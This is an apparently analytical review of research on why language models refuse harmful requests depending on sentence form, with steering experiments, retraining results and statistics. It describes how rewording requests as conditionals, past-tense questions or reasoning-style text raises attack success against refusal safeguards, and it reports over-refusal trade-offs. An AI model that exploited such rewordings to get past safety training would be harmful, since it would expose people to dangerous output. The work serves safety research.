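Under the clean rule, changing the form signal $S$ alone should have no effect on refusal. Strengthening the imperative feature made Gemma-2 2B refuse all 97 harmful requests it had previously answered. If the harm signal $H$ did not change, the clean rule is false for this model. Klerings and colleagues describe the feature as having "no clear semantic relevance to harmfulness", but they did not measure $H$ during steering.

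Features whose labels seem unrelated to harm can make this same model treat a request as harmful. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features that sustain refusal in Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In Gemma, it found a group whose automatic labels often mention punctuation or programming, though a few mention harm. When asked about the benefits of meditation with the whole group strengthened on the first token of the input, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at a higher setting it refused to answer. If the imperative feature also makes a question look more harmful to the model, the clean rule can explain all 97 refusals. The reply inversion task would test whether it does, by strengthening the feature and then asking the model whether the request could cause harm.

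A more basic problem for the strict conjunction is that Gemma-2 2B, without any steering, refused 603 of the 700 harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, or about 86%. It also kept refusing most harmful commands after Klerings and colleagues weakened the imperative feature. A conjunction could still hold if many questions and conditionals carry enough of the form signal to pass a threshold, but then the form condition would no longer be whether the request is a command.

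The data therefore support only half of their claim that command form is "necessary but not sufficient" for refusal. It is not sufficient, because the model answered 75 of the 100 borderline benign commands, but nothing in the data shows that it is necessary.

### A product or a sum

Klerings and colleagues infer the soft conjunction because steering flipped more harmful answers (100%) than borderline benign ones (55.4%). A weighted sum also predicts this difference. The refusal rates without steering allow a better comparison. Rephrasing commands as conditionals lowered the refusal rate by 24 percentage points for harmful requests (from 100% to 76%) and by 17 points for borderline benign ones (from 25% to 8%), so in percentage points, form mattered only slightly more when the request was harmful.

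Percentage points are a poor scale here because a refusal rate can't go above 100%, however far form pushes harmful commands past the threshold. Log-odds, the logarithm of refusals divided by answers, have no such ceiling. Suppose a request's score varies randomly around $aH + bS$, with noise that follows a logistic curve (close to a bell curve). The log-odds of refusal then rise linearly with the average score, so under a weighted sum a change of form shifts them equally for harmful and benign requests, whereas under the soft conjunction it shifts them more for harmful ones.

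The calculation below uses counts from Klerings and colleagues, who did not make this comparison. It adds 0.5 to every count, a standard correction, because the log-odds for 100 refusals and 0 answers would otherwise be infinite.

| Request | Refused | Answered | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | 100 | 0 | ln(100.5 / 0.5) = 5.30 |
| Harmful conditional | 76 | 24 | ln(76.5 / 24.5) = 1.14 |
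| Borderline benign command | 25 | 75 | ln(25.5 / 75.5) = −1.09 |
| Borderline benign conditional | 8 | 92 | ln(8.5 / 92.5) = −2.39 |

The effect of form is the difference between command and conditional, and the interaction is the difference between those two effects:

$$(5.30 - 1.14) - (-1.09 + 2.39) = 4.16 - 1.30 = 2.86.$$

Command form multiplies the odds of refusal by about 64 for harmful requests and by about 4 for borderline benign ones. For the uncertainty, add the reciprocals of the eight corrected counts and take the square root:

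$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100.5} + \tfrac{1}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{76.5} + \tfrac{1}{24.5} + \tfrac{1}{25.5} + \tfrac{1}{75.5} + \tfrac{1}{8.5} + \tfrac{1}{92.5}} \approx 1.50.$$

The 95% interval is $2.86 \pm 1.96 \times 1.50$, or about −0.1 to 5.8. A weighted sum predicts zero, which is just inside.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the empty cell, whose term, $1/0.5$, contributes 2.00 of the 2.24 under the square root. If the model had answered a single harmful command, the interaction would fall to 1.75. Using declaratives instead of commands avoids the empty cell, since the model refused 98 harmful and 30 borderline benign declaratives. The interaction is then about 1.0, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.6.

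The published table may also contain an error. Klerings and colleagues report that steering flipped 65.5% of 92 answered benign conditionals and 52.2% of 87 answered nominalised requests. Neither percentage gives a whole number of requests, but both do if the percentages are exchanged (52.2% is 48 of 92, and 65.5% is 57 of 87). If they swapped the percentages, the calculation above stands. If they swapped the counts, the model refused 13 benign conditionals instead of eight, the interaction is 3.4, and its interval, 0.5 to 6.3, excludes zero.

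The calculation treats all 400 responses as independent, although the same requests appear as commands and as conditionals. Ignoring this pairing usually makes an interval too wide. A paired analysis would require data on which benign requests changed from refusal to answer, and the totals don't include that.

A weighted sum could also produce a positive interaction by itself. Borderline benign requests vary widely in how dangerous they look. If they vary more than the harmful ones do, many will be too far from the threshold for form to change the outcome, so form will have a smaller average effect on benign requests even if it shifts every score by the same amount. The data therefore lean towards an interaction, but a sceptic can reasonably still explain them with a weighted sum.

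### Everyday commands

Klerings and colleagues offer another piece of evidence for a conjunction. They gave three models 60 everyday commands from the public dataset No Robots, ten tries each, and compared the refusal rates with those for the commands in JBB-Behaviors.

| Model | Harmful | Borderline benign | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 99% | 35% | 0% |
| Apertus 8B | 94% | 20% | 1% |
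| Gemma-2 9B | 90% | 10% | 0% |

They conclude that refusal needs some harm signal as well as an imperative. The result does rule out command form alone as the cause of refusal. But a weighted sum predicts the same rates as long as form by itself can't reach the threshold. In the earlier worked example, a command with no harm signal would score 1.0 under the weighted sum, below the threshold of 1.5.

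The control would be more informative if it included steering, because only the weighted sum predicts that enough added form will make a model refuse a request with no harm signal. Prakash and colleagues came close to running this test when they raised their group of features on everyday requests. At one setting, Gemma refused to explain how to make pasta. This refusal may not support the weighted sum, because at a lower setting the answer began "Making Pasta: A Recipe for Disaster", which suggests that the steering had created a harm signal. At the highest setting, the answer was nonsense.

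### What the imperative feature was up against

The comparison with three random features may be uneven in the size of the push, as well as in how Klerings and colleagues selected the features. They gave the random features the same steering coefficient as the imperative feature, but they scaled each push by a feature's maximum activation. If they used each feature's own maximum, any random feature with a lower maximum than the imperative feature received a smaller push.

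Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used more careful controls in a related experiment on Qwen3 1.7B, which steered three features together. They compared these with five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the combined push and for how nearly perpendicular the features were. The control features were active on ordinary text but unrelated to the behaviour under study. Although all five sets pushed equally hard, the share of answers they garbled ranged from 8% to 54%. None reproduced the original set's specific failure, in which recipes kept their layout but had placeholder codes in place of ingredients. This comparison is much better evidence for a specific effect than a comparison with arbitrary features.

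Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that tests with random directions can make steering look less damaging than it is. In Gemma-2 2B, steering with three real features together garbled 58.3% of answers to unrelated tasks, while random directions of the same strength garbled 1.7%. A low failure rate under random steering therefore doesn't show that a real feature works without damaging the model. The usual checks for very short answers and repeated words can miss the damage too. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's Qwen experiments, these checks flagged no broken text even though the variety of words had dropped to about a third of normal. Klerings and colleagues read samples of the steered output, which partly guards against this problem.

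The 100% and 55.4% flip rates would not be evidence about sentence form in particular if features unrelated to grammar, but with an equally strong predicted effect on refusal, also flipped all the harmful requests and about half of the benign ones.

### Labels and dictionaries

The case for a conjunction of harm and form also depends on the feature's label, which can leave out much of what the feature responds to. Yeo and colleagues sorted features into harm and refusal by the effect of intervening on them, rather than by their automatic explanations, which they consider potentially unfaithful. Prakash and colleagues tested how well people can interpret such features. Three annotators saw the explanation and the most activating texts for each of 70 features, and chose which kinds of unsafe request the feature related to. Their majority choice agreed with the features' actual activity on unsafe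 requests only 13.42% of the time. Part of the disagreement comes from a broad definition of activity, since some features that the annotators matched to no kind of unsafe request counted as active on every kind.

The features depend on which autoencoder is used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Another autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma might contain no imperative feature, or several.

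### Steering outside the normal range

Klerings and colleagues added a feature for imperative verbs at every token of the prompt, at one and a half times its maximum activation. In an ordinary command, that feature would probably be most active around the verb. A natural sentence is unlikely to produce the pattern they added, so the model may have refused for reasons that never apply to real requests.

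Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can mislead. They built a tiny network that gives class A inputs a positive score and class B inputs a score of zero. They then added the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs, just as researchers add a refusal direction to harmless requests. Both inputs switched to class A, but one got its whole score from a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. When they moved that input's altered activation back into the range of natural class A activations, the input no longer switched. A switch therefore does not by itself confirm that the added direction carries the distinction the network uses.

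The conditions behind their artificial example are common. They tested three popular methods of altering activations, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and each moved activations further than natural variation would. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. The unnatural size of these changes doesn't affect the claim that strengthening the imperative feature causes refusal, because the model did refuse. But it could undermine the claim that refusal of real commands works through this feature, and the weakening experiment, which tests that claim more directly, had a much smaller effect.

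### Backup features

Weakening can instead make a cue look less important than it is. Prakash and colleagues started from 861 harmful requests and looked for sets of features whose removal would end the refusal. They limited the search to features aligned with the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of the word "I", which typically begins a refusal. This left 2,538 distinct features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

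Many of these features were inactive when the model read the request (1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama). Leaving them out of the intervention reduced the number of requests on which it succeeded from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama, even though removing a feature that is already at zero has no direct effect. Prakash and colleagues infer that removing the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and take over. Other researchers have seen the same kind of self-repair in language models and named it the hydra effect.

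If command form has backup features too, the others could compensate when one imperative feature is weakened. The eight harmful answers that weakening produced, or the 23 answers of any kind, would then understate how much refusal of commands depends on form. This makes the case against calling command form "necessary" less strong, but it doesn't explain the 603 refusals of requests that were not commands. It is also unclear whether the backup features are related to form. Prakash and colleagues excluded the first two layers they examined, where they say features typically encode grammar, because removing those features made the text incoherent.

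They also looked for interactions between features, using a factorization machine. This is a statistical model that predicts an outcome from feature activations $x_i$ as

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j.$$

The first two terms are a weighted sum. The last term adds a product for every pair of features, with a strength given by the vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ that the model learns for them. The first two terms would be enough to express a weighted sum of harm and form, but a soft conjunction would need a product.

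In Llama, removing only the features that this method newly identified ended the refusal for 330 of the 372 requests. Removing the top features found by a linear probe, which has no product terms, ended it for 101. Prakash and colleagues conclude that refusal features "interact in a fundamentally non-linear manner".

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The factorization machine's features were ranked by their similarity to features already known to be important, while the probe's were ranked by the size of their weights, which gave the factorization machine an advantage. Both the factorization machine and the probe learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, not refused requests from answered ones. In Gemma, the model in the main steering experiment, removing only the newly identified features ended the refusal for just eight requests. The silent features are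 better evidence, because they show that the effect of one feature can depend on whether another is present. This makes an interaction between harm and sentence form more plausible but does not show that one exists.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate the accounts, researchers would have to vary harm and form independently and in several steps, then fit something like

$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_H H + \beta_S S + \beta_{HS}\, H S,$$

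where $R$ is the refusal signal before any threshold. The accounts differ in what they predict when $S$ rises.

| Account | Effect of more form on a request with no harm signal | Effect as harm increases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean rule | none | none |
| Soft conjunction | none | grows |
| Weighted sum | $R$ rises | stays the same |
| Task account | none | grows, unless something else already marks the request as an assignment |

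The requests would range from everyday to clearly harmful on the same topics, and people would rate how harmful each one is. Each request would be written as a command, a question and an indirect request such as "Could you write a letter for me?" The everyday requests matter most because, when harm is absent, sentence form would still affect refusal if the two effects add but not if they multiply, however the harm signal is rescaled.

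Researchers could also adjust $H$ without changing the wording of the prompt. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed the features for specific kinds of harm in Gemma-2 2B, the activity of the refusal features fell by 48%, compared with 5% when they suppressed a random set of features 100 times larger. Gradually suppressing harm features while strengthening form would show directly whether the effect of form shrinks along with harm.

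The form signal should come from pairs of harmless commands and questions with the same content, and steering should keep activations within the range that real sentences produce. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows one way to check the range. It compared the shift that steering caused in Gemma 3 with natural variation at the same token over 3,000 trials. It also steered at the next token, where the shift was about as large but the effect on the model's stated confidence was very different, so general disruption could not explain the result. Steering can instead use the method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which moves activations along the curved surface that natural ones occupy rather than in a straight line that may leave it.

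Each form direction would need a few dozen control directions unrelated to grammar, matched to it in the actual size of the push and the predicted effect on refusal. At every step the researchers would measure $H$ again, with a probe and with the reply inversion question, to check that adding form had not also increased harm.

They would also record how often the model refuses over repeated tries, since $R$ captures only one direction. To avoid another empty cell, the main comparison should use requests that the model refuses about half the time. With four such groups, the standard error of the interaction is about $\sqrt{16/n}$ for $n$ requests per group. Detecting an interaction of 1.0 in log-odds, about the size the declaratives suggest, would take roughly 125 requests per group for a four-in-five chance of success. JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful requests, and Gemma-2 2B refuses all of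 them when they are phrased as commands.

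## Retraining on more varied sentence forms

If refusal depends on sentence form because of the examples a model learned from, changing those examples should change the dependence. Klerings and colleagues counted sentence forms in the training data of three open model families, then trained one base model three times, varying the safety examples. When the safety examples mixed sentence forms instead of using only commands, the attack success rate for conditional requests fell from 85% to 8%, but the rate for commands rose from 0% to 23%. A version trained with no safety examples also gave harmful answers far more often to conditionals than to commands, so the safety examples can't be the only cause of the dependence.

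### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues used a parser to classify English user prompts from each training stage of OLMo 3, Apertus and Tülu 3 as commands or questions, based on each prompt's final sentence. Most were commands at every stage.

| Model family | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | (no such stage in the audit) |
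| Tülu 3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

The program was almost perfect at telling commands from questions in the reworded JBB-Behaviors requests, but those are short and tidy. Training prompts include maths problems, code and pasted documents, where the last sentence may not contain the request. Klerings and colleagues acknowledge that the audit has no figures for conditionals or nominalised requests. This is a significant gap because the conditional was the worst form in all 16 models they tested. The program would probably classify a conditional that ends "how would they do it?" as a question.

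In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the safety examples contain a more even mix of commands and questions than the rest of the data. So two of the three families don't fit the simplest explanation of the gap, which is that the models saw refusals mostly after commands.

About 12% of the Tülu 3 SFT prompts concern safety and non-compliance. As a rough calculation, suppose half of these are commands and half are questions, so that each group makes up 6% of all prompts. Commands make up 73% of all prompts, so about 8% of commands (6 in 73) would be safety examples, compared with 22% of questions (6 in 27). A model that learned only this correlation would refuse questions more often than commands, the opposite of what Klerings and colleagues found. The calculation overstates the contrast between refusals and ordinary answers, because Lambert and colleagues also included harmless requests among the safety examples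 to discourage over-refusal.

Klerings and colleagues respond that the surplus of commands in the rest of the data is enough to make refusal depend on form anyway. They don't explain how hundreds of thousands of commands with helpful answers would make a model refuse commands more often. The model may come to treat commands as the standard kind of request and apply what it learns in fine-tuning, including refusal, mainly to them. It's also possible that even a balanced mix of commands and questions contains too few conditionals for refusal to carry over to them.

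### Three versions of one model

To test the effect of the data directly, Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama-3.1 8B model on a 10% sample of the Tülu 3 SFT data, about 94,000 examples. They cut safety examples to 1% of the sample, about 940, because models trained with SFT but no later preference training tend to over-refuse.

They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction:

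$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means learning about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training so few numbers may preserve more of the base model's behavior than full fine-tuning would.

Of the three versions, one had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased only as commands, and one had them in a mixture of sentence forms, which Llama-3.3 70B produced by rewording the safety requests. The table shows each version's ASR@10 on the 100 harmful JBB-Behaviors requests.

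| Form | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Declarative | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Question, present tense | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Question, past tense | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Question, future tense | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Question, passive voice | 76% | 49% | 13% |

Safety examples phrased as commands made the model safer on other forms too. The attack success rate (ASR@10) was 31 points lower than without safety examples for present-tense questions and 22 points lower for declaratives, so the model had learned something broader than "refuse harmful commands". However, the rate was only 12 points lower for nominalised requests and 5 points lower for conditionals. ASR@10 may hide some progress on conditionals, because a request can get fewer harmful answers in ten tries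 and still count as a successful attack.

Training on mixed forms reduced the average rate across the eight forms from 41% to about 12%. Klerings and colleagues report that the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for conditionals. An attacker could switch to commands, the form that works best against the mixed version, so the worst case fell from 85% to 23%.

They report one result per version, with no repeated runs. Lambert and colleagues found that SFT results vary with the random seed, which sets the random choices in training, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The average benchmark score of their 8-billion-parameter model varied by only 0.3 points across five seeds. Safety scores may vary more than that average, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop of 77 points.

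### Why commands became the weakest form

Klerings and colleagues suggest two reasons for the rise from 0% to 23% on commands. The ordinary training data still consists mostly of commands with helpful answers, so training strongly favors complying with commands. The mixed version also has fewer safety examples phrased as commands. An even split across the eight forms would leave fewer than 120 examples for each. The researchers think the effect may weaken with more training data.

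The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the other forms would have had no more examples, yet none of their rates is above 13%. The ordinary commands probably contribute too. Bianchi and colleagues' even mixture, which included about 1,000 commands, worked about as well as commands alone, so enough harmful commands can apparently overcome their effect.

Some of the protection may also have been lost because the researchers dropped any safety example that Llama-3.3 70B still refused to reword after five tries. If those were mostly the most blatant requests, the mixed version was trained on fewer examples of refusing them.

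Refusal in the mixed version still depends on form, but in the opposite direction. The model now gives harmful answers to commands more often than to conditionals, by 15 points with a margin of error of about 10. Under the conjunctive rule, command form contributes to refusal, but in this model it apparently makes refusal less likely. Any such rule therefore comes from the particular training data and is not a fixed feature of how language models refuse.

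### Testing on the forms used in training

The commands-only and mixed versions share a base model, training method and ordinary data. Apart from the dropped examples, they differ only in the form of the safety examples. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the form of safety examples can cause a large gap in refusal between sentence forms.

The retraining experiment is weaker evidence about what causes the gap in released models. The commands-only version is more one-sided than the actual Tülu 3 safety data, and the released models also went through preference training and, in many cases, reinforcement learning. Klerings and colleagues present the retraining as a check on the cause rather than a general fix, since any dataset will have some biases.

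The experiment also can't show that the mixed version learned to ignore form. The same model reworded both the training and the test requests using the same list of forms, so the test included no new forms, even if its topics were new. A model could do equally well by learning a separate rule for each form, such as "refuse harmful conditionals" and "refuse harmful questions about the past". Leaving one form out of training and then testing the model on it would help distinguish these explanations.

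Both accounts of refusal could explain the improvement. If refusal depends on harm alone, the varied examples may have strengthened the harm signal $H$ for conditionals and questions, which had been too weak to pass the threshold. If refusal depends on harm and form together, the examples may have reduced the weight of form. Klerings and colleagues did not probe or steer the retrained models, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Running their probe on all three versions would show whether $H$ rose, and steering an imperative feature would show whether that feature still affects refusal.

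### Refusals that precede the safety examples

The version with no safety examples gave a harmful answer to 90 of the 100 conditionals but to only 38 of the commands. From safest to least safe, the forms ranked in a very similar order in this version and the commands-only version, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean the same order). Commands and declaratives were the safest forms in both, and past-tense questions and conditionals were the least safe. Much of the pattern therefore existed before training on any dedicated safety examples.

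The model may still have seen some refusals during fine-tuning. The Tülu 3 data includes 100,000 real conversations between users and GPT-4 from the WildChat collection, and GPT-4 probably refused some of those users. When Lambert and colleagues removed the dedicated safety datasets from the full SFT data, the average safety score of their 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93.1 to 74.7. WildChat is unlikely to be the main source of the considerable safety that remained, because removing WildChat instead of the safety datasets raised the score to 95.2.

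The more likely source is pretraining. Klerings and colleagues used a base model "to start clean", without any refusal habits that depended on form, but base models already refuse some harmful requests. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models on harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama-3 8B refused 48%, Qwen-2.5 7B 35% and Mistral 7B 16%. Developers can also deliberately increase safety during pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to pretraining reduced attack success on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant reduced it to 1.01%.

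Base models also refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the base version of OLMo 3 7B refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests in XSTest and 5.5% of the safe ones, and that its pretraining data includes texts containing refusals. The model gave harmful answers to 27.3% of the unsafe requests, so about 16% got neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Klerings and colleagues report only attack success for their three versions, so it is unclear how many of the 62 commands without a harmful answer were refused.

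No one has yet reported how a base model responds to the eight forms, so the pattern in the version without safety examples could come from either pretraining or the ordinary fine-tuning data. Pretraining seems more likely, because ordinary data full of answered commands should make a model more compliant with commands, not less.

### The role of the opening words

The first words of an answer strongly affect whether a base model refuses. When Wang and colleagues began OLMo 3's answers with an apologetic opening, the model refused 99.4% of the unsafe XSTest requests and 89.1% of the safe ones. An opening typical of step-by-step reasoning made it more selective, and it refused 81.9% of the unsafe requests and 4.2% of the safe ones. Some other openings made it refuse fewer unsafe requests. The benefit of the reasoning opening did not extend to two Qwen3 base models, where a similar opening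 reduced refusals of unsafe requests.

This suggests one way in which grammar could matter. For a request $x$, the overall chance of refusal is an average over the possible openings $c$:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, c).$$

A model may often begin its reply to a command with "Sure" or "I'm sorry", but may answer a hypothetical question by going straight into an explanation. If so, rewording a command as a hypothetical question could reduce refusals by making the model less likely to open with an apology, even if it detects the harm equally well in both requests. Researchers could test this by starting the replies to a command and its conditional version with the same words and checking whether the gap in refusal rates disappears.

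The opening words of a response seem to explain only a small part of the gap. Deep alignment trains models to return to a refusal even after a harmful answer has begun, so that safety depends less on those first few words. If conditionals got past refusal mainly by changing those words, this training should have helped considerably. When Klerings and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2 9B, the difference in ASR@10 between commands and the worst form fell only from 25 points to 19.

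Wang and colleagues also show that training can make an arbitrary word affect a model's answers. In OLMo 3's data, "Okay" often introduces step-by-step reasoning. They replaced it with "chicken" throughout a dataset used late in pretraining and retrained the model on it. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy on a set of maths problems was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data.

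The edited data no longer contained "Okay", but starting an answer with it still improved the model's reasoning, probably because the model had learned the association earlier. This experiment tested reasoning, not refusal, but it shows that later training can add a cue without erasing an older one. If base models already refuse commands more readily than conditionals, safety fine-tuning might likewise hide that tendency without removing it.

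### Past-tense refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), who studied past-tense rewording, also tried to fix the weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful JBB-Behaviors requests, each paired with the answer "Sorry, I can't help with that". They then tested the model on the other 50 harmful requests, with up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each, and measured over-refusal on the 100 borderline benign requests in the same dataset.

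| Share of refusals in the training mix | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on the three mixes with the most refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but made the model refuse many benign requests. The 2% mix is a more reasonable compromise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that it gave lower rates of attack success and over-refusal than Llama-3 8B, which had 27% and 19%, and they expect more data to improve the trade-off. The measured attack success rates of zero are also uncertain, because a test of 50 requests would find no successful attacks about 8% of the time even if the true rate were 5%.

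All the refusals in the training data followed past-tense questions, but the borderline benign requests were commands, so the model had not simply learned to refuse past-tense questions. It may have partly learned to refuse certain topics, since half of the benign requests were paired with harmful ones from the training set.

Every mix contained the same number of refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed the proportions by varying the number of ordinary conversations, from roughly 19,300 in the 2% mix to 900 in the 30% mix. Over-refusal therefore rose because the model was trained on fewer ordinary requests with helpful answers. This is a concern for the Llama model trained on mixed forms, because its training data included a great many harmless commands but probably far fewer harmless conditionals or nominalised requests. It may have reached 8% on harmful conditionals partly by refusing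 conditionals too readily.

Klerings and colleagues do not report over-refusal for their three versions, but they do report four tests of general ability. On these, the mixed version scored within about three points of the commands-only version. On grade-school maths problems, which usually end in a question, the mixed version scored 59.5% and the commands-only version 56.9%, so the mixed version can't have learned to refuse questions in general. These differences may be noise. The version without safety examples scored almost four points lower than the commands-only version on a test of factual knowledge, and 940 safety examples are unlikely to have taught the model enough facts to explain that gap. Scores on maths and factual knowledge are also weak evidence of how the model handles harmless conditionals, especially ones that resemble harmful requests.

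The wording of the training refusals may have contributed to the over-refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo. All 394 used the same stock sentence, with no explanation of what was wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the answers in safety data into a stock refusal and an explanation. They found that training on stock refusals made models rely more on superficial cues, while training on the explanations alone led to fewer refusals of harmless requests at a similar level of safety.

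## Sentence templates and writing styles as cues

Grammatical mood is one of many patterns that a model could learn to associate with refusing or complying. Klerings and colleagues allow for "potentially other factors" and mention studies in which emotion, exaggerated politeness or a multiple-choice format made models more compliant. Two studies by overlapping teams examine sentence patterns and requested answer styles in more detail. In both, adding a command sometimes made models less safe. The task account, in which models use form as a clue to the kind of task the user is setting, explains this better than a rule that requires an imperative for refusal.

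### Linking a sentence pattern to a subject

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in a body of text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where is Paris located?", which runs adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. Templates divide sentences much more finely than grammatical mood does. "What food do they eat in Paris?" is also a question, but it has a different template.

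If questions about countries usually follow one template, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever it meets that template, without taking in the rest of the question. Shaib and colleagues call a template $\tau$ spuriously predictive in a subject area $d$ if it is far more common there than in the data as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau).$$

To test whether models learn such links, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on 21,606 sentences about pairs from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The wording was deliberately vague, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", which the model had to complete with "France".

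The researchers then tested each pair with five versions of the template. In-domain tests used the template that the model had seen with that type of fact, and cross-domain tests used a template from another type. The table gives the share of correct answers as in-domain / cross-domain. The Paris questions illustrate the five versions, but the test sentences were statements.

| Version | Illustration | 1B | 7B | 13B |
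|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

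Borrowing a template roughly halved the score for the exact wording, while replacing words with their opposites hardly changed it. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. However, at least one of the antonym sentences reverses the meaning twice, by having the subject "lack a superficial detachment" from the object, which makes the antonym result less striking. Random words in the same sequence of parts of speech scored at most 0.24 in-domain, so the sequence alone is a weak cue. A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore an exception in this experiment.

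The cross-domain errors are more informative. One template had appeared in training with facts about what kind of thing something is. When the researchers used it with Catalonia, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". This counted as a mistake, but the sentence was so vague that the template was the main clue to the intended fact. The model had learned to use the template to identify the task.

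Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates. On a sentiment-classification task with synonyms, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But in these tests they counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. A model that fails with the exact wording will often fail with synonyms too, so part of the drop follows from the definition. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that OpenAI trained the model on FlanV2.

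### Refusal rates with wording from other tasks

To test refusal, Shaib and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. OLMo-2 7B Instruct refused 40% of the unmodified requests. The researchers then added wording typical of either step-by-step reasoning exercises or mathematics problems, before or after the request. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Version of the added wording | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
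|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Random words | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

Wording from reasoning exercises lowered the refusal rate in nine of the ten cases, and lowered it most when the exact wording was placed at the start. Shaib and colleagues write that the mathematics wording also reduces refusals, though by less, but in their figures the refusal rate rose in eight of ten cases.

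The reasoning wording opens with a command. If refusal required both harm and an imperative, or depended on a weighted sum in which commands count towards refusal, adding a command should have left the refusal rate unchanged or raised it. The rate instead fell from 40% to 2.5%, which contradicts both hypotheses unless the added text also lowered the harm signal $H$. Shaib and colleagues did not measure $H$.

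The task account can explain the fall with one change. In its simplest version, refusal depends on harm and on how strongly a request reads as an assignment. A reasoning exercise is plainly an assignment, so that version would predict refusals too. Suppose instead that the model has learned how often each kind of task leads to a refusal:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{\text{training examples of task } k \text{ that end in a refusal}}{\text{all training examples of task } k}.$$

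According to Shaib and colleagues, the reasoning data contain no refusals, so $\rho$ is zero for that task. A request that resembles a reasoning exercise would then be less likely to trigger a refusal, even if it is a command.

The increase with mathematics wording is harder to explain. Mathematics problems presumably seldom lead to refusals either, so $\rho$ should be low for them too. Unlike a single requirement for imperatives, the task account allows different tasks to have different effects, but it did not predict this increase. In nine of the ten comparisons, the model refused more often when the wording came after the request than before it. The model may decline a harmful request that ends in a fragment of a mathematics problem simply because the combination is confusing.

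The part-of-speech sequence explains little of the pattern. Synonyms preserve the sequence, but the synonym version of the reasoning wording lowered refusals only to 35.7% when it came first, a drop barely outside sampling error. The highest rate, 78.5%, came from a paraphrase that changed the sequence. The model seems to have responded more to particular words, or to the task they suggested, than to grammar.

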